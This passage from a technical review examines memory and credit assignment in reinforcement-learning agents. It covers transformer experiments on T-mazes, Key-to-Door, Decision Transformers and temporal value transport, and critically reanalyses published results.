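Hallway is the task closest to MiniGrid-Memory. In the three tasks with large gains, the plain transformer trained for 600 passes through the data and AttentionTuner for 300, so extra training does not explain AttentionTuner's gains. The plain transformer's averages combine runs that succeeded almost every time with runs that hardly ever did. In Mortar Mayhem, only one of its five runs got past both flat stretches in the loss curve. The architecture could evidently represent a solution, but training usually failed to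 find it.

The two small gains that were not statistically significant have different likely causes. In Searing Spotlights, the expert's matrix sets a target weight of 1 for every earlier step, which the head cannot match because its weights must sum to 1. In Counting, even when the head attends to the right rooms, the agent still has to work out whether the count is odd or even, so the difficulty may be state tracking.

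Yue and colleagues also published attention maps of all eight heads after training on Mortar Mayhem. With the memory loss, the chosen first-layer head attends to the correct command for each movement. Without it, no head shows the complete pattern, although the first head in the second layer shows part of it. The first result mainly confirms that the memory loss trained the head as intended. The success rates are better evidence that attending to those commands helps the agent. The map for the transformer trained without the memory loss is harder to interpret, because Yue and colleagues do not say whether it comes from the successful run or one of the failures.

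They chose the first layer because its tokens are closest to the original observations. But applying the loss to one head in a middle layer worked just as well, with success rates of 100% in Mortar Mayhem and 99.8% in Hallway. Applying it in the last layer lowered the success rate in Mortar Mayhem to 39.9%, with large differences between runs. By that layer, each token contains information from other tokens, so attending to the position of a command may no longer retrieve the command in a usable form.

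### How much help the agent needs

Recorded pairs for 10% of the episodes were enough for almost perfect success in Mortar Mayhem and Hallway. With pairs for 1%, the success rates were 80.3% and 96.7%, respectively. Yue and colleagues state that even 0.1% helps, but the evidence is weak. In Mortar Mayhem, the rate rose only from 20.8% to 23%. In Hallway, it rose from 42% to 79.7% over five runs, but the confidence intervals extended about 40 points or more on either side.

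The pairs also have to be fairly accurate. In Mortar Mayhem, randomly shifting the recalled step with a standard deviation of five steps did not hurt performance, but a standard deviation of 20 steps brought the success rate back down to 21.2%.

The plain transformer could learn the same tasks from more data, but it needed four times as many demonstrations in Mortar Mayhem and twice as many in Hallway. Yue and colleagues calculate that labelling one episode replaces 40 additional demonstrations in both tasks and reduces human labour by factors of 16 and 14. However, they count every demonstration in the larger data set. Counting only the added ones gives 30 and 20 demonstrations per labelled episode, and a labour saving of about 12 and 7 times.

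Yue and colleagues describe the benefit as better "long-term credit assignment", which they define as attributing consequences to actions over long periods. AttentionTuner does not have to do this, because its training uses no rewards and the demonstrations already contain the right action at every step. A wrong prediction produces an error immediately, and the network has to learn which earlier observation would have prevented it.

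The term "credit assignment" is defensible in an older sense, since researchers on recurrent networks also use it for the problem of getting an error signal back to an earlier input. But Yue and colleagues relate their result to Ni and colleagues' finding that attention does not improve long-term credit assignment. That finding is about crediting actions for delayed rewards, which the AttentionTuner experiments do not test.

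### Estimating the value of an observation

*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* proposes that an agent estimate for itself how much each observation is worth. Let U(A | B) be the return the agent can expect, judged from information B, if it chooses its present action using only information A and acts optimally afterwards. The value of an additional observation x is then

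Λ(x) = U(A ∪ {x} | B) − U(A | B)

In the five-cell corridor, suppose a correct turn gives a reward of 1 and a wrong turn gives 0. The agent can expect at most 0.5 without the sign and 1 with it, so the sign is worth 0.5. A corridor cell is worth nothing, because an observation has no value unless it changes the agent's action, however strongly it predicts a reward.

This definition also handles observations that matter only in combination. In MiniGrid-Memory, the correct turn depends on both the first object and the arrangement of the far objects, so the first object has no value until the arrangement is known. Its value is then the full difference between guessing the turn and knowing it. If two observations contain the same information, the proposed method removes the later one from the comparison and credits the earlier one.

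To estimate these values, the agent would first learn Q-values from stored episodes with their full histories. It would then hide randomly chosen observations and train a network to predict the same Q-values from the rest of each history. This would let it compare acting with and without the cue using only episodes in which it saw the cue. The estimate could be too low if later actions reveal the hidden observation, as when an agent encodes the cue in its timing or path.

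For retrieval, the method would choose the set of memories with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for each memory. With a penalty of 0.1, fetching the sign in the T-maze has an average net benefit of 0.4. If the agent turns left by default, though, the formula taken literally would fetch the sign only when it points right, because the agent already turns correctly when it points left. Applying this rule exactly would require knowing the sign before deciding whether to fetch it. The paper therefore suggests judging candidates from the memories retrieved at the previous step, an approximation that has not been tested.

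The same quantity would credit the action that revealed the observation. Suppose an agent has to step aside to see the sign, as in the Active T-Maze, and γ is 1. Its expected return is 0.5 without the sign, and seeing the sign adds 0.5, so the method would set the learning target for stepping aside to at least 1. This avoids waiting for TD updates to carry the reward back one step at a time. The paper proves that the target is never too high if all the quantities are exact, but estimation errors could push it too high because the method takes the larger of two noisy targets.

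In the paper, "observation credit assignment" means learning which observations to seek out. This includes assigning credit to actions, because the agent has to learn the value of the action that brings the cue into view.

The researchers have not yet implemented the estimator. Their experiment tests a separate retrieval mechanism called Memory Navigation, trained with PPO. It stores observations by place and time, and the agent learns to move a pointer through this store in small steps. The observations it reaches enter the context of a Transformer-XL. The table shows how quickly the agents learned the 17 × 17 MiniGrid-Memory map with a context of five tokens, after training on a smaller map.

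| Agent | Steps to reach an average return of 0.95 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Navigation | 0.59 million | 6 |
| Retrieval that selects an absolute position | 0.94 million | 6 |
| No retrieval | 1.38 million | 3 |

Moving a pointer in small steps seems easier to learn than selecting a position directly, at least on this map. The experiment does not show whether value of information would provide a better learning signal. Retrieval made learning faster but was not necessary.

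In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' work, the agent learns from rewards which stored observation to discard, as it would learn any other action. The problem of assigning credit to an observation becomes one of assigning credit to an action, because discarding the cue in the corridor doesn't affect the reward until the junction. In MiniGrid-Memory, an agent that could choose which two observations to keep did better than one that always kept the latest two. With a fixed memory size, however, the agent spent more steps without the cue in longer mazes. Some of that increase is unavoidable because longer mazes take more steps, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues take it to mean that learning what to keep becomes harder.

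### Learning what to write and how to act

When a gradient does reach a stored observation, it can improve the agent in two ways. It can change how the network represents that observation, or, if the environment is also differentiable, it can continue back to the actions that led to the observation. Li and colleagues call the first representation credit and the second closed-loop credit.

Their simplest example has a position s that depends on earlier actions. The agent stores n = m × s and later takes the action a = c × n. The number m also influences the earlier actions, so the effect of m on the later action through the stored number has two parts:

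da/dm = c × s + c × m × ds/dm

The first part is representation credit, because it changes what the network stores for the same position. The second is closed-loop credit, because a different m would have led the agent to a different position. In a longer episode, some gradient paths combine the two.

Li and colleagues tested both routes by training small transformers to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path for 32 steps. They blocked the routes without changing what the network could read from memory. With accurate velocity readings, blocking either route or both changed the final error by at most 0.3% on average. Without velocity readings, the agent had to infer its speed from earlier positions. Blocking all credit through memory then raised the error by 34%, while removing the memory raised it by 107%. Much of the memory's benefit therefore came from reading the stored vectors, even when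 later errors could not improve how the network wrote them.

In the first 16 runs without velocity readings, blocking representation credit raised the error by 26% and blocking closed-loop credit raised it by 15%. When the researchers reduced the gradient by a fifth at each step through the simulated physics, closed-loop credit no longer helped, but representation credit remained important. They predicted that the error increase from blocking closed-loop credit would shrink more than the increase from blocking representation credit, and it did in 14 of 16 new runs.

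In a simulated aircraft, however, blocking closed-loop credit made almost no difference, apparently because representation credit could replace it. Training on a cart that balances a pole was too unstable for a comparison.

Gradients can't pass through the walls and doors of an ordinary gridworld, so a maze agent has to learn from rewards how its actions affect what it later sees. The part of the gradient that passes through the agent's stored representations is more relevant to mazes, because GTrXL blocks it by caching states. Cutting the gradient made performance 34% worse in a short flying task. That result doesn't show how much the cut matters in a T-maze, but it is a reason to test it there.

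Li and colleagues also found that the size of a gradient did not predict how much the agent was harmed by blocking it. With slight noise in the velocity readings, the representation part was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient, because other parts partly cancelled it, yet blocking it did no harm. The small gradients in the T-maze example can explain why learning starts slowly, but they are not enough to predict whether an agent will eventually learn.

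### Preferences built into attention

Some heads initially attend much more to certain positions than to others, which weakens the early learning signal for positions that receive little attention. Suppose a head with 50 tokens in its context gives 90% of its attention to the latest one and divides the rest equally. If the cue is an earlier token, it gets a weight of 0.002, instead of 0.02 under uniform attention, and the initial signal is about ten times weaker.

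Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found "Markov heads" in Decision Transformers initialized with the weights of the language model GPT-2. In these heads, the product of the query and key matrices has positive diagonal entries that are much larger on average than the other entries, so the attention score mainly measures how similar two tokens are. With random embeddings, a token resembles itself more than any other token, so the head attends mostly to the latest token.

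Three of the 12 heads in the first layer had this property, and all three kept it after fine-tuning on control tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these heads "can never be switched", but their theorem covers only a limited number of updates.

Starting from GPT-2 helped in tasks where the current state is almost enough to choose an action. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the score rose from 67.4 to 77.9. Starting from GPT-2 hurt performance in PointMaze, where the agent sees its own position and the goal but not the walls. In the largest maze, the average episode grew from 195 steps to 257. Adding a small network that adjusts the influence of each attention head reduced this to 203. As the context grew from 10 to 50 steps, this network reduced the total weight of the Markov heads from 0.40 to 0.17.

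These results fit the idea that attending too heavily to the latest token interferes with memory, but the many other weights taken from GPT-2 could also explain them. Zhao and colleagues tested two language models without Markov heads on the robot tasks, and these helped less than GPT-2 did. Repeating that comparison in PointMaze would show more directly whether the Markov heads caused the longer episodes.

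A designer can also build in a preference on purpose. De Dios Allegue and colleagues compared two kinds in their Atari agent. A hard window blocks all tokens more than L steps back. A Gaussian prior instead adds

−(distance − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

to each score, where the head learns both the preferred distance μ and the spread σ. The Gaussian prior produced the 77% gain mentioned earlier, and combining it with a hard window did worse than using it alone.

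A smooth prior may not help in a long corridor. The Atari agent started with μ = 6 and σ = 1. For a cue 49 steps back, that prior would lower the attention score by about 925, making the weight so close to zero that almost no gradient from the error at the junction would reach the cue. With σ = 20, the reduction would be only 2.3. A narrow prior centred on 49 steps would make the cue easy to find in a corridor of exactly that length, but would direct the head to the wrong cell in most other corridors.

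## When remembering is not enough: credit for early actions

An agent that can remember a cue may still never learn to go and look at it. In the Active T-Maze, the agent gets no reward for stepping back to read the cue until it turns at the junction, so learning to step back is a credit assignment problem. Ni and colleagues designed the maze to compare this problem with the pure memory problem of the Passive T-Maze.

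### Credit assignment length

Suppose an agent with history hₜ takes action aₜ and then follows its policy. The expected sum of its next n rewards is

Gₙ(hₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ | hₜ, aₜ]

An action is greedy if no other action has a higher Q-value. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length of the history as

c(hₜ) = the smallest n for which Gₙ(hₜ, a\*) > Gₙ(hₜ, a′)

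where a\* is a greedy action and the inequality must hold for every non-greedy action a′. In words, it is the number of steps of reward that one must add up before the best action first looks better than the others.

A policy's length is the largest value over all the histories it can produce. Optimal policies for the same task can have different lengths, so the task's length is the smallest among them. Ni and colleagues give an example with two optimal policies whose lengths are 2 and 3.

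### A five-step example

In a five-step Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the cue, four cells left of the junction. The best policy moves right four times and then turns. The agent receives a penalty of 1/4 whenever it is behind this pace.

In the five-step Active T-Maze, the junction is two cells to the right of the start, and the cue is one cell to the left. The best policy moves left once, right three times, and then turns. From the second step on, the agent receives a penalty of 1/3 whenever it is behind this pace. If it moves right at the first step instead, it reaches the junction early, waits there without penalty, and has to guess which way to turn.

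The table gives the expected undiscounted sum of rewards after different first actions, assuming the agent then acts as well as it can.

| Steps of reward added up | Passive: right | Passive: stand still | Active: left, to the cue | Active: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the passive maze, the better action at every decision stands out after one step, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the two possible first actions look the same until the fifth reward, so the length is 5. Each cell added to the corridor increases the credit assignment length by 1 in the active maze but doesn't change it in the passive maze.

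Only one decision in the active maze has this long delay. Once the agent has read the cue, any wasted step brings an immediate penalty, and the correct turn brings an immediate reward.

### Memory and credit can vary separately

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people opening a safe. Alice recalls a passcode she set a month ago. She needs a long memory, but her reward comes as soon as she enters the code. Bob uses a key that he picked up a month ago and has been able to see ever since. He has nothing to remember, but his reward for picking up the key comes a month later.

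Gridworlds and other test tasks show the same range of combinations. These are Ni and colleagues' estimates:

| Task | Longest episode | Memory length of the best policy | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | Whole episode | 1 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | Short | Whole episode |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | Whole episode | Whole episode |
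| Simulated robots with hidden velocities | 1,000 | 2 | Short |

In Umbrella Length, the agent makes one choice at the start, the observation shows that choice throughout, and the reward for it comes at the end.

The credit assignment length depends heavily on how the experimenter sets the rewards. Bakker's original T-maze requires the same memory as the Passive T-Maze, but it doesn't penalize the agent for walking back along the corridor. A wrong step therefore only delays the final reward, and Ni and colleagues put the credit assignment length close to the length of the whole episode. In the Passive T-Maze, they reduce it to 1 by adding small penalties for wrong steps.

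### What the length leaves out

Two tasks with the same credit assignment length can differ greatly in difficulty. In the Active T-Maze, reading the cue raises the expected return from 0.5 to 1. If a wrong turn gave a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, reading the cue would raise the expected return by only 0.05, but the credit assignment length would not change.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also ignores random variation in the rewards along the way. In the variant of Key-to-Door from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the ten apples give a total reward of either 10 or 100, which makes the benefit of picking up the key harder to detect. Suppose both totals are equally likely and the door gives a reward of 5. An agent that compared average returns would need about 650 episodes with the key and 650 without it before the difference was twice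 its standard error. If the apples always gave the same total, one episode of each kind would be enough.

The word "first" in the definition can also mislead. Suppose a good action leads to the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and a bad one to 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0. The length is 1, because the good action is ahead after one step. But the bad action is ahead after two, three and four steps, so an agent that looked that far ahead would choose the bad action.

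Researchers have traditionally assigned credit by working backward from a reward, asking which past actions contributed to it. Ni and colleagues trace this approach to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and Richard Sutton in 1984. It identifies particular actions instead of giving one number for the worst case, but it requires a way to tell which actions made a difference. For example, if a second key lay beside the door in Key-to-Door, picking up the first key would still come before the reward but would not be necessary for it.

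### The 2023 experiments

Ni and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the Active T-Maze with credit assignment lengths from 20 to 500, and on an image-based Key-to-Door task with lengths from 60 to 500. They used double deep Q-learning in the T-Maze and soft actor-critic in Key-to-Door, with ten random seeds for each setting. Both networks received the whole episode as context.

The transformer did better than the LSTM at lengths around 100 in both tasks. At length 250, neither network solved either task, although the same kind of transformer had recalled a cue over 1,500 steps in the Passive T-Maze.

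Larger transformers did better only at moderate lengths. Ni and colleagues compared networks with one layer and one head, two layers and two heads, and four layers and four heads. The two larger networks did much better than the smallest at lengths up to 100 in the Active T-Maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, but they also failed on the long versions. The four-layer network did about as well as the two-layer network, or worse. Because the number of heads changed along with the number of layers, the experiment does not show which of them helped. Adding layers to the LSTM made little difference.

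### Whether credit is the obstacle

Ni and colleagues argue that credit assignment is the bottleneck in the Active T-Maze. They reason that the transformer's memory is good enough because it succeeds in much longer passive mazes. They also rule out exploration as the problem because the agents' returns are above 0. The maze gives a positive reward only for reaching the correct goal, so the agents must at least have learned to walk to the junction.

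This argument works for the transformer but not for the LSTM, which was already struggling at a length of 250 in the passive maze. Even for the transformer, it leaves out part of the exploration problem, because an agent that reaches the junction has explored the corridor but may not have often tried stepping back to the cue.

The training settings suggest that it rarely did. Ni and colleagues list 4,000 training episodes for the Active T-Maze. The rate of random actions falls to 1/T over the first 400 episodes and then stays there. If the agent prefers to go right at the start, it steps left only when a random action happens to be "left", which has a probability of 1/(4T) per episode. At T = 250, that comes to

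3,600 × 1/1,000 = 3.6

detours in the rest of training. Later random actions would spoil about half of these, since an agent that takes the detour has no steps to spare. Detours are more common in the first 400 episodes, but the agent then acts so randomly that it hardly ever reaches the junction in time. In the passive maze, by contrast, it sees the cue in every episode.

The estimate depends on the agent's initial preference. No first action brings an immediate penalty, so some agents may prefer left by chance. But "right" is the best action in every later corridor cell, so a network is likely to prefer it at the start too. Ni and colleagues report returns but not how often the agents visited the cue, which would have settled this.

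Even an agent that visits the cue gains nothing until it learns to use it. If it turns correctly with probability q after seeing the cue, the detour adds q − ½ to its expected return. An agent that still guesses has q = ½, so the detour adds nothing and all first actions are equally good. The agent therefore has no reason to seek out the cue, and without seeking it out, it gets little practice at using it. The task's credit assignment length does not reflect this problem because it is defined for an agent that already acts optimally.

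Discounting further weakens the signal. Ni and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so a reward at the end of a 250-step episode is worth 0.99²⁴⁹, or 0.08, at the first step. For an agent that uses the cue perfectly, the detour adds 0.18 to the estimated value in a 100-step episode, 0.04 at 250 steps and 0.003 at 500. Discounting does little harm in the passive maze, where every decision has an immediate consequence.

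The best evidence that these problems are not the only ones comes from a more capable agent. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) trained a transformer that solved the Passive T-Maze at 10,000 steps, the most that would fit in the processor's memory. It learned values for many discount factors at once and normally acted on one of at least 0.999, which would still make the detour in a 250-step maze worth 0.39. Grigsby and colleagues also changed the exploration schedule to include more random actions near the beginning and end of an episode than in between, so an agent in the active maze would have tried the detour much more often. Yet they report that their transformer brought no significant improvement in the active maze.

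This result supports Ni and colleagues' explanation, but Grigsby and colleagues report it in one sentence, without scores or maze lengths, and do not state whether the new exploration schedule applied to the active maze. A more conclusive experiment would force the agent to step left until it had learned to use the cue, then let it choose its first action. If it kept visiting the cue, the original failure would have been mostly due to poor exploration and not having learned to use the cue. If it stopped visiting the cue despite being able to use it, the problem would be assigning credit to the first action.

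### Why attention does not shorten the chain

Attention lets a network look back at earlier observations, but the reward for an early action lies in the future. In Q-learning, the target for stepping left at the first step is

r₁ + γ × max Q(h₂, a)

A transformer computes Q(h₂, a) from only the first two observations, because the causal mask prevents it from using anything later. The final reward can therefore affect this estimate only through the estimates for every step in between, as in the earlier three-cell example of TD learning.

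The gradient from an error at the junction has a direct path to the cue, so it can improve how the network encodes and retrieves the cue, but it does not raise the target for the action that brought the cue into view. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, an update at the junction may happen to change the first estimate as well, but not necessarily in the right direction.

*Memo* (2025) attributes more efficient credit assignment to transformers. This efficiency comes from this gradient path and concerns observation credit. In the paper's T-maze, the agent can only walk forward until it chooses a room at the end, so no early action needs credit.

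However, the length of the chain may not be the main difficulty. In double deep Q-learning, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the network, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. The copy takes about 200 updates to catch up, so if the network fitted every target immediately, the reward would need roughly 200T updates to affect the value estimate at the first step. With one update for every four steps, 4,000 episodes provide 1,000T updates, five times as many as necessary. If the number of episodes was the same for all lengths, this margin would be as large at 250 steps as at 100, so something else must get worse as the maze gets longer, such as the accumulated errors in the estimates, the effect of discounting or the rarity of detours.

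Memory can affect those errors. In the corridor, an agent that has seen the cue should expect a return of 1 (before discounting), and one that has not should expect 0.5, although both see the same cells. The value network's estimates must reflect this difference at every step between the cue and the junction. If they do not depend on the cue for a stretch of the corridor, they are the same there with and without the detour, and the detour's advantage does not propagate back past that stretch.

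The same is true in Key-to-Door. The agent can act well without remembering whether it picked up the key, but it needs that memory to estimate values accurately in the apple room. An agent may thus need memory to learn an action that it can perform without memory. This could explain why transformers and additional layers helped at lengths around 100, even though they did not change the TD updates.

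One way to shorten the chain is to change the targets. A method called TD(λ) mixes the next estimate with the rewards that actually followed:

target at step t = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × next estimate + λ × target at step t + 1]

With λ = 0, this is ordinary TD learning. With λ = 1, the final reward reaches the first step immediately, but so does the random variation in between. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024) set λ from a learned model's predictions of what will happen next. The target passes through several steps at once when events are nearly certain, and otherwise the agent relies more on its estimates. Ramesh and colleagues found that this solved some problems much faster than ordinary TD(λ). A T-maze corridor should suit the method, because almost everything between the cue and the junction is predictable.

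The network's architecture can matter more if the agent learns by sending gradients through a model of the environment. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) show that the usual transformer models produce indirect gradient paths. They propose models in which gradients flow more directly from predicted rewards to earlier actions, and these produced better policies in tasks with long delays. Attention can connect a late reward to an early action in these models because they predict the reward from the actions, whereas the Q-learning agents in the T-maze experiments have no such model.

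### Results since 2023

In *Stable Hadamard Memory*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) report that a different kind of memory can solve a long Key-to-Door task. Their agent stores its past in a matrix of numbers. At every step, it multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the current input, then adds new content, so it can erase some entries and preserve others. They designed the factors to avoid shrinking the learning signal to nothing over many steps.

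They tested versions with apple phases of 250 and 500 steps and trained each agent with soft actor-critic for two million steps. Their agent reached a high success rate in both versions. The others, including a GPT-2-style transformer and a GRU, showed no meaningful learning. Each result is an average of just three runs, but the agents differed only in their memory.

This is hard to reconcile with Grigsby and colleagues' view that the choice of sequence model does not affect the credit problem. Most likely, the better memory improved the value estimates in the apple room. Le and colleagues did not test this, but they could have checked whether those estimates were higher when the agent had the key. The memory may also have made it easier to learn from images.

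In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later experiment to the 2023 Active T-Maze. Their agent turns each transition into a vector and adds the vectors together, so its memory contains no direct record of their order. They compared it with an LSTM and a GPT-2-style transformer in mazes of length 200 to 600, using double deep Q-learning. The summed memory performed well at every length. The LSTM kept up with it to a length of 400 but declined at 600. The transformer did worse than in the passive maze, where it had earned the best possible return at every length.

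The LSTM's result suggests that the 2023 failure in the 250-step maze was not a fixed limit of Q-learning. Hwang and colleagues trained for 80,000 episodes, 20 times as many as Ni and colleagues. By the earlier calculation, an agent trained for that long in a 250-step maze would try the detour by chance about 72 times after the early phase of exploration, instead of 3.6.

But their maze also differs in ways that make a direct comparison unreliable. The agent sees its own coordinates, and the penalty depends on its latest move instead of on whether it has fallen behind. The maze blocks any move towards the junction at the first step, so skipping the cue no longer gives the agent a head start. The maze also shows a false cue at the start, and Hwang and colleagues do not specify whether that cue is random. If it always indicates the wrong goal, an agent could solve the maze by going the opposite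 way, without visiting the real cue.

According to the published reward formula, stepping back to the cue earns 1/L less than standing still, where L is the length of the corridor. In the longest maze, where L is 600, the difference is about 0.0017. With the discount factor of 0.99, the better chance of a correct turn adds only about 0.0012 to the expected discounted return from the first step, so an agent with accurate value estimates would skip the cue. This could explain the LSTM's decline, but it also makes the summed memory's success at 600 puzzling, unless its value estimates were inaccurate or it exploited the false cue.

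Hwang and colleagues report the better of two runs for each agent, so the scores measure what an agent can achieve but not how reliably it does so. The comparison may also disadvantage the transformer because it had only one layer, whereas Ni and colleagues had found that two layers worked best in the Active T-Maze.

The 2023 finding is still the standard reference. Nangue Tasse and colleagues repeat it, and in 2026 Li and colleagues still wrote that transformers do not make long-term credit assignment easier. The later experiments support this for GPT-2-style transformers, which had trouble with the early action in both tasks. But two other types of memory did much better under the same learning algorithms, so the experiments do not support the broader idea that memory has no influence on how actions are credited.

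## Key-and-door rooms solved with hindsight

The online agents that failed in long Key-to-Door rooms had to pass the value of the key backwards one step at a time. A Decision Transformer, which learns from finished episodes, does not need to do this. Chen and colleagues tested it on Key-to-Door and argue that transformers can assign credit directly through self-attention.

### Learning from random walks

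In Chen and colleagues' version, the middle room is empty and the only reward comes at the door. They trained on recordings of random play, and the network's context covers the whole episode. They compared the Decision Transformer with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a TD method for recorded data that is designed to keep its value estimates low. They also trained agents to imitate either all the recordings or only the successful ones. The table gives the success rates.

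| Method | 1,000 recorded episodes | 10,000 recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitation of successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| CQL | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitation of all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random actions | 3.1% | 3.1% |

If the recorded walks succeeded as often as random play, the smaller data set contained about 31 successes and the larger one about 310. The Decision Transformer therefore learned a good policy from very few successes. CQL performed almost the same with ten times as much data.

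Since the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is 1 at every step of a successful episode until the agent reaches the door, and 0 at every step of a failed one. It therefore labels each early action with the final outcome. When the network learns to predict actions from the history h and a return-to-go of 1, it learns

P(a | h, success) = P(a | h) × P(success | h, a) ÷ P(success | h)

Suppose a random walker is next to the key with one step left in the first room. Only one of its four actions picks up the key, and a walker with the key later reaches the door 15% of the time. The formula gives that action a probability of (0.25 × 0.15) ÷ (0.25 × 0.15) = 1, because none of the other three can lead to success. The walker's low success rate with the key and its distance from the door don't affect this result.

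If moves have predictable results, an agent that followed these probabilities exactly would succeed every time, since it would never take an action that made success impossible. If results depend partly on chance, the agent can learn to copy worse actions that succeeded by luck. Suppose the recordings contain two actions equally often, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds half the time. A third of the successes then come from the worse action, so an agent that imitates successes takes it a third of the time and succeeds in 83% of episodes. *Q-learning* would aim for the better action every time. This fits the results of *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), which compared methods on games and simulated robots and found that CQL, a form of Q-learning, does best when the data are poor and the environment is highly random.

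### Imitating only the successes

The agent trained only on successful episodes is the most informative control. It receives no rewards or return-to-go, and all its training episodes have the same outcome, so it cannot connect the reward with the key. It still succeeds 95.1% of the time, because every successful episode includes picking up the key. Selecting only successful episodes therefore handled the part of credit assignment that matters here before training began.

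This sorting assigns credit crudely, since an action that bumps into a wall gets as much credit as the one that picks up the key. It works because useless moves vary between successful episodes, while every success includes the key pickup. Comparing episodes this way avoids the long delay without identifying which action mattered in any particular episode.

Despite this result, a Decision Transformer may do more than imitate successes. With 1,000 episodes it did slightly better than the filtered imitator, although Chen and colleagues give no error margins for this task. On the Atari game Breakout, where they used little data, it scored 267.5. Imitating all the data scored 138.9, and imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% scored at most 108.2. A network can evidently learn something useful from failed episodes, such as how the game responds to its moves.

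*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the comparison on simulated robots with rewards only at the end. The filtered imitator, a small feedforward network without attention, averaged 78.2 on nine sets of walking and running data, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. On two tasks with a robot arm, it averaged 0.89 against 0.86. The Decision Transformer had a context of a single time step in the arm tasks, so it could not have succeeded by attending to earlier ones. Omori and colleagues argue that when rewards come only at the end, the return-to-go only separates good episodes from bad ones. These tasks need little memory, but the same explanation fits Key-to-Door.

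### What the attention figure shows

For their attention figure, Chen and colleagues changed the network to predict returns as well as actions, and withheld the first return-to-go. The network's estimate of the chance of reward changed during an episode. In one successful episode, it attended most to the steps around picking up the key and reaching the door. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had associated those events with the reward, which allowed it to predict returns accurately.

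The figure combines the attention from all time steps, so it does not show at which later step the network attended to the key. It also comes from the modified network, not the one that succeeded in 94.6% of episodes. The attention in the bright areas could have helped the agent recall the key to choose an action, recall it to predict the reward, or learn to pick it up.

The agent is least likely to be recalling the key in order to act, since a good policy for Key-to-Door needs little memory. Predicting the return needs more, because the reward depends on the key, and Ni and colleagues put the task's reward memory length at the whole episode. An ordinary Decision Transformer has less need to look back than one that predicts returns, because in the recorded episodes a return-to-go of 1 in the empty room already implies that the agent has the key.

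An experimenter could test whether the trained agent needs to recall the key room in order to act by masking attention from the last room to the key room. If the agent still walks to the door, it did not need that recall. To test whether the agent uses the recall to predict return, the experimenter could swap the key-room activations between an episode where the agent picks up the key and one where it doesn't, then check whether the predicted return changes accordingly.

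Neither test would show how credit was assigned during training. Testing that would require blocking attention between the rooms throughout training. The agent would probably still learn to pick up the key, because the return-to-go directly labels the action in the key room. The causal mask also prevents the key-room token from attending to the door, so attention cannot bring the outcome to that token. The opposite test would keep attention intact but shuffle the return labels between episodes. If the agent then stopped picking up the key, the labels were necessary.

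Work on simulated robots gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a Decision Transformer can perform well without attending in a way that matches the task. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023) cites an experiment in which a Decision Transformer performed almost as well after researchers replaced its attention parameters with those learned in a different environment. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), the attention was fairly scattered even though recent steps contained most of what the robots needed.

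### Sending value back to a remembered moment

Attention can help assign credit to actions if the training algorithm uses it to change the rewards. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, temporal value transport. Its agent is an LSTM, not a transformer, but it reads from an external memory with softmax attention. The agent stores a vector at every step and learns to reconstruct its observations from these vectors, which helps the vectors retain useful details.

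When the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds an artificial reward to the remembered step:

added reward = α × w × V

Here w is the attention weight on that step, V is the value the agent predicts just after the retrieval, and α is a discount applied once per transport. The algorithm leaves out the most recent steps, which ordinary TD learning can handle.

Suppose the agent picks up a key at step 40 and reaches the door at step 500, where it predicts a value of 5 and puts a weight of 0.8 on the pickup. With α = 0.9, the pickup receives an added reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. Under ordinary discounting with a factor of 0.96 per step, a reward of 5 at the door would be worth only about 0.00000004 at step 40.

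Hung and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 30 seconds of apple collecting between the key and the door. The agent first picked up the key by chance in a few episodes. At the door, it learned to retrieve memories of the first room because they helped predict the reward. Each retrieval then sent value back to the actions around the pickup, a step called value transport, and the agent learned to fetch the key reliably. Three agents without value transport, including an otherwise identical one, did not.

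This comparison is much better evidence than the Decision Transformer's figure that attention can help assign credit, because it removes the link between attention and reward but keeps the memory. The agent retrieves memories to make predictions, and the added reward turns that retrieval into credit for an action.

Value transport was not always necessary. An LSTM without discounting solved the task when the apple rewards varied little, but did worse as they varied more. Hung and colleagues explain that when the apple rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio for learning about the key is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Value transport largely avoids this noise because it skips the apple room. In the key room, its learning targets varied almost a hundred times less than the undiscounted returns.

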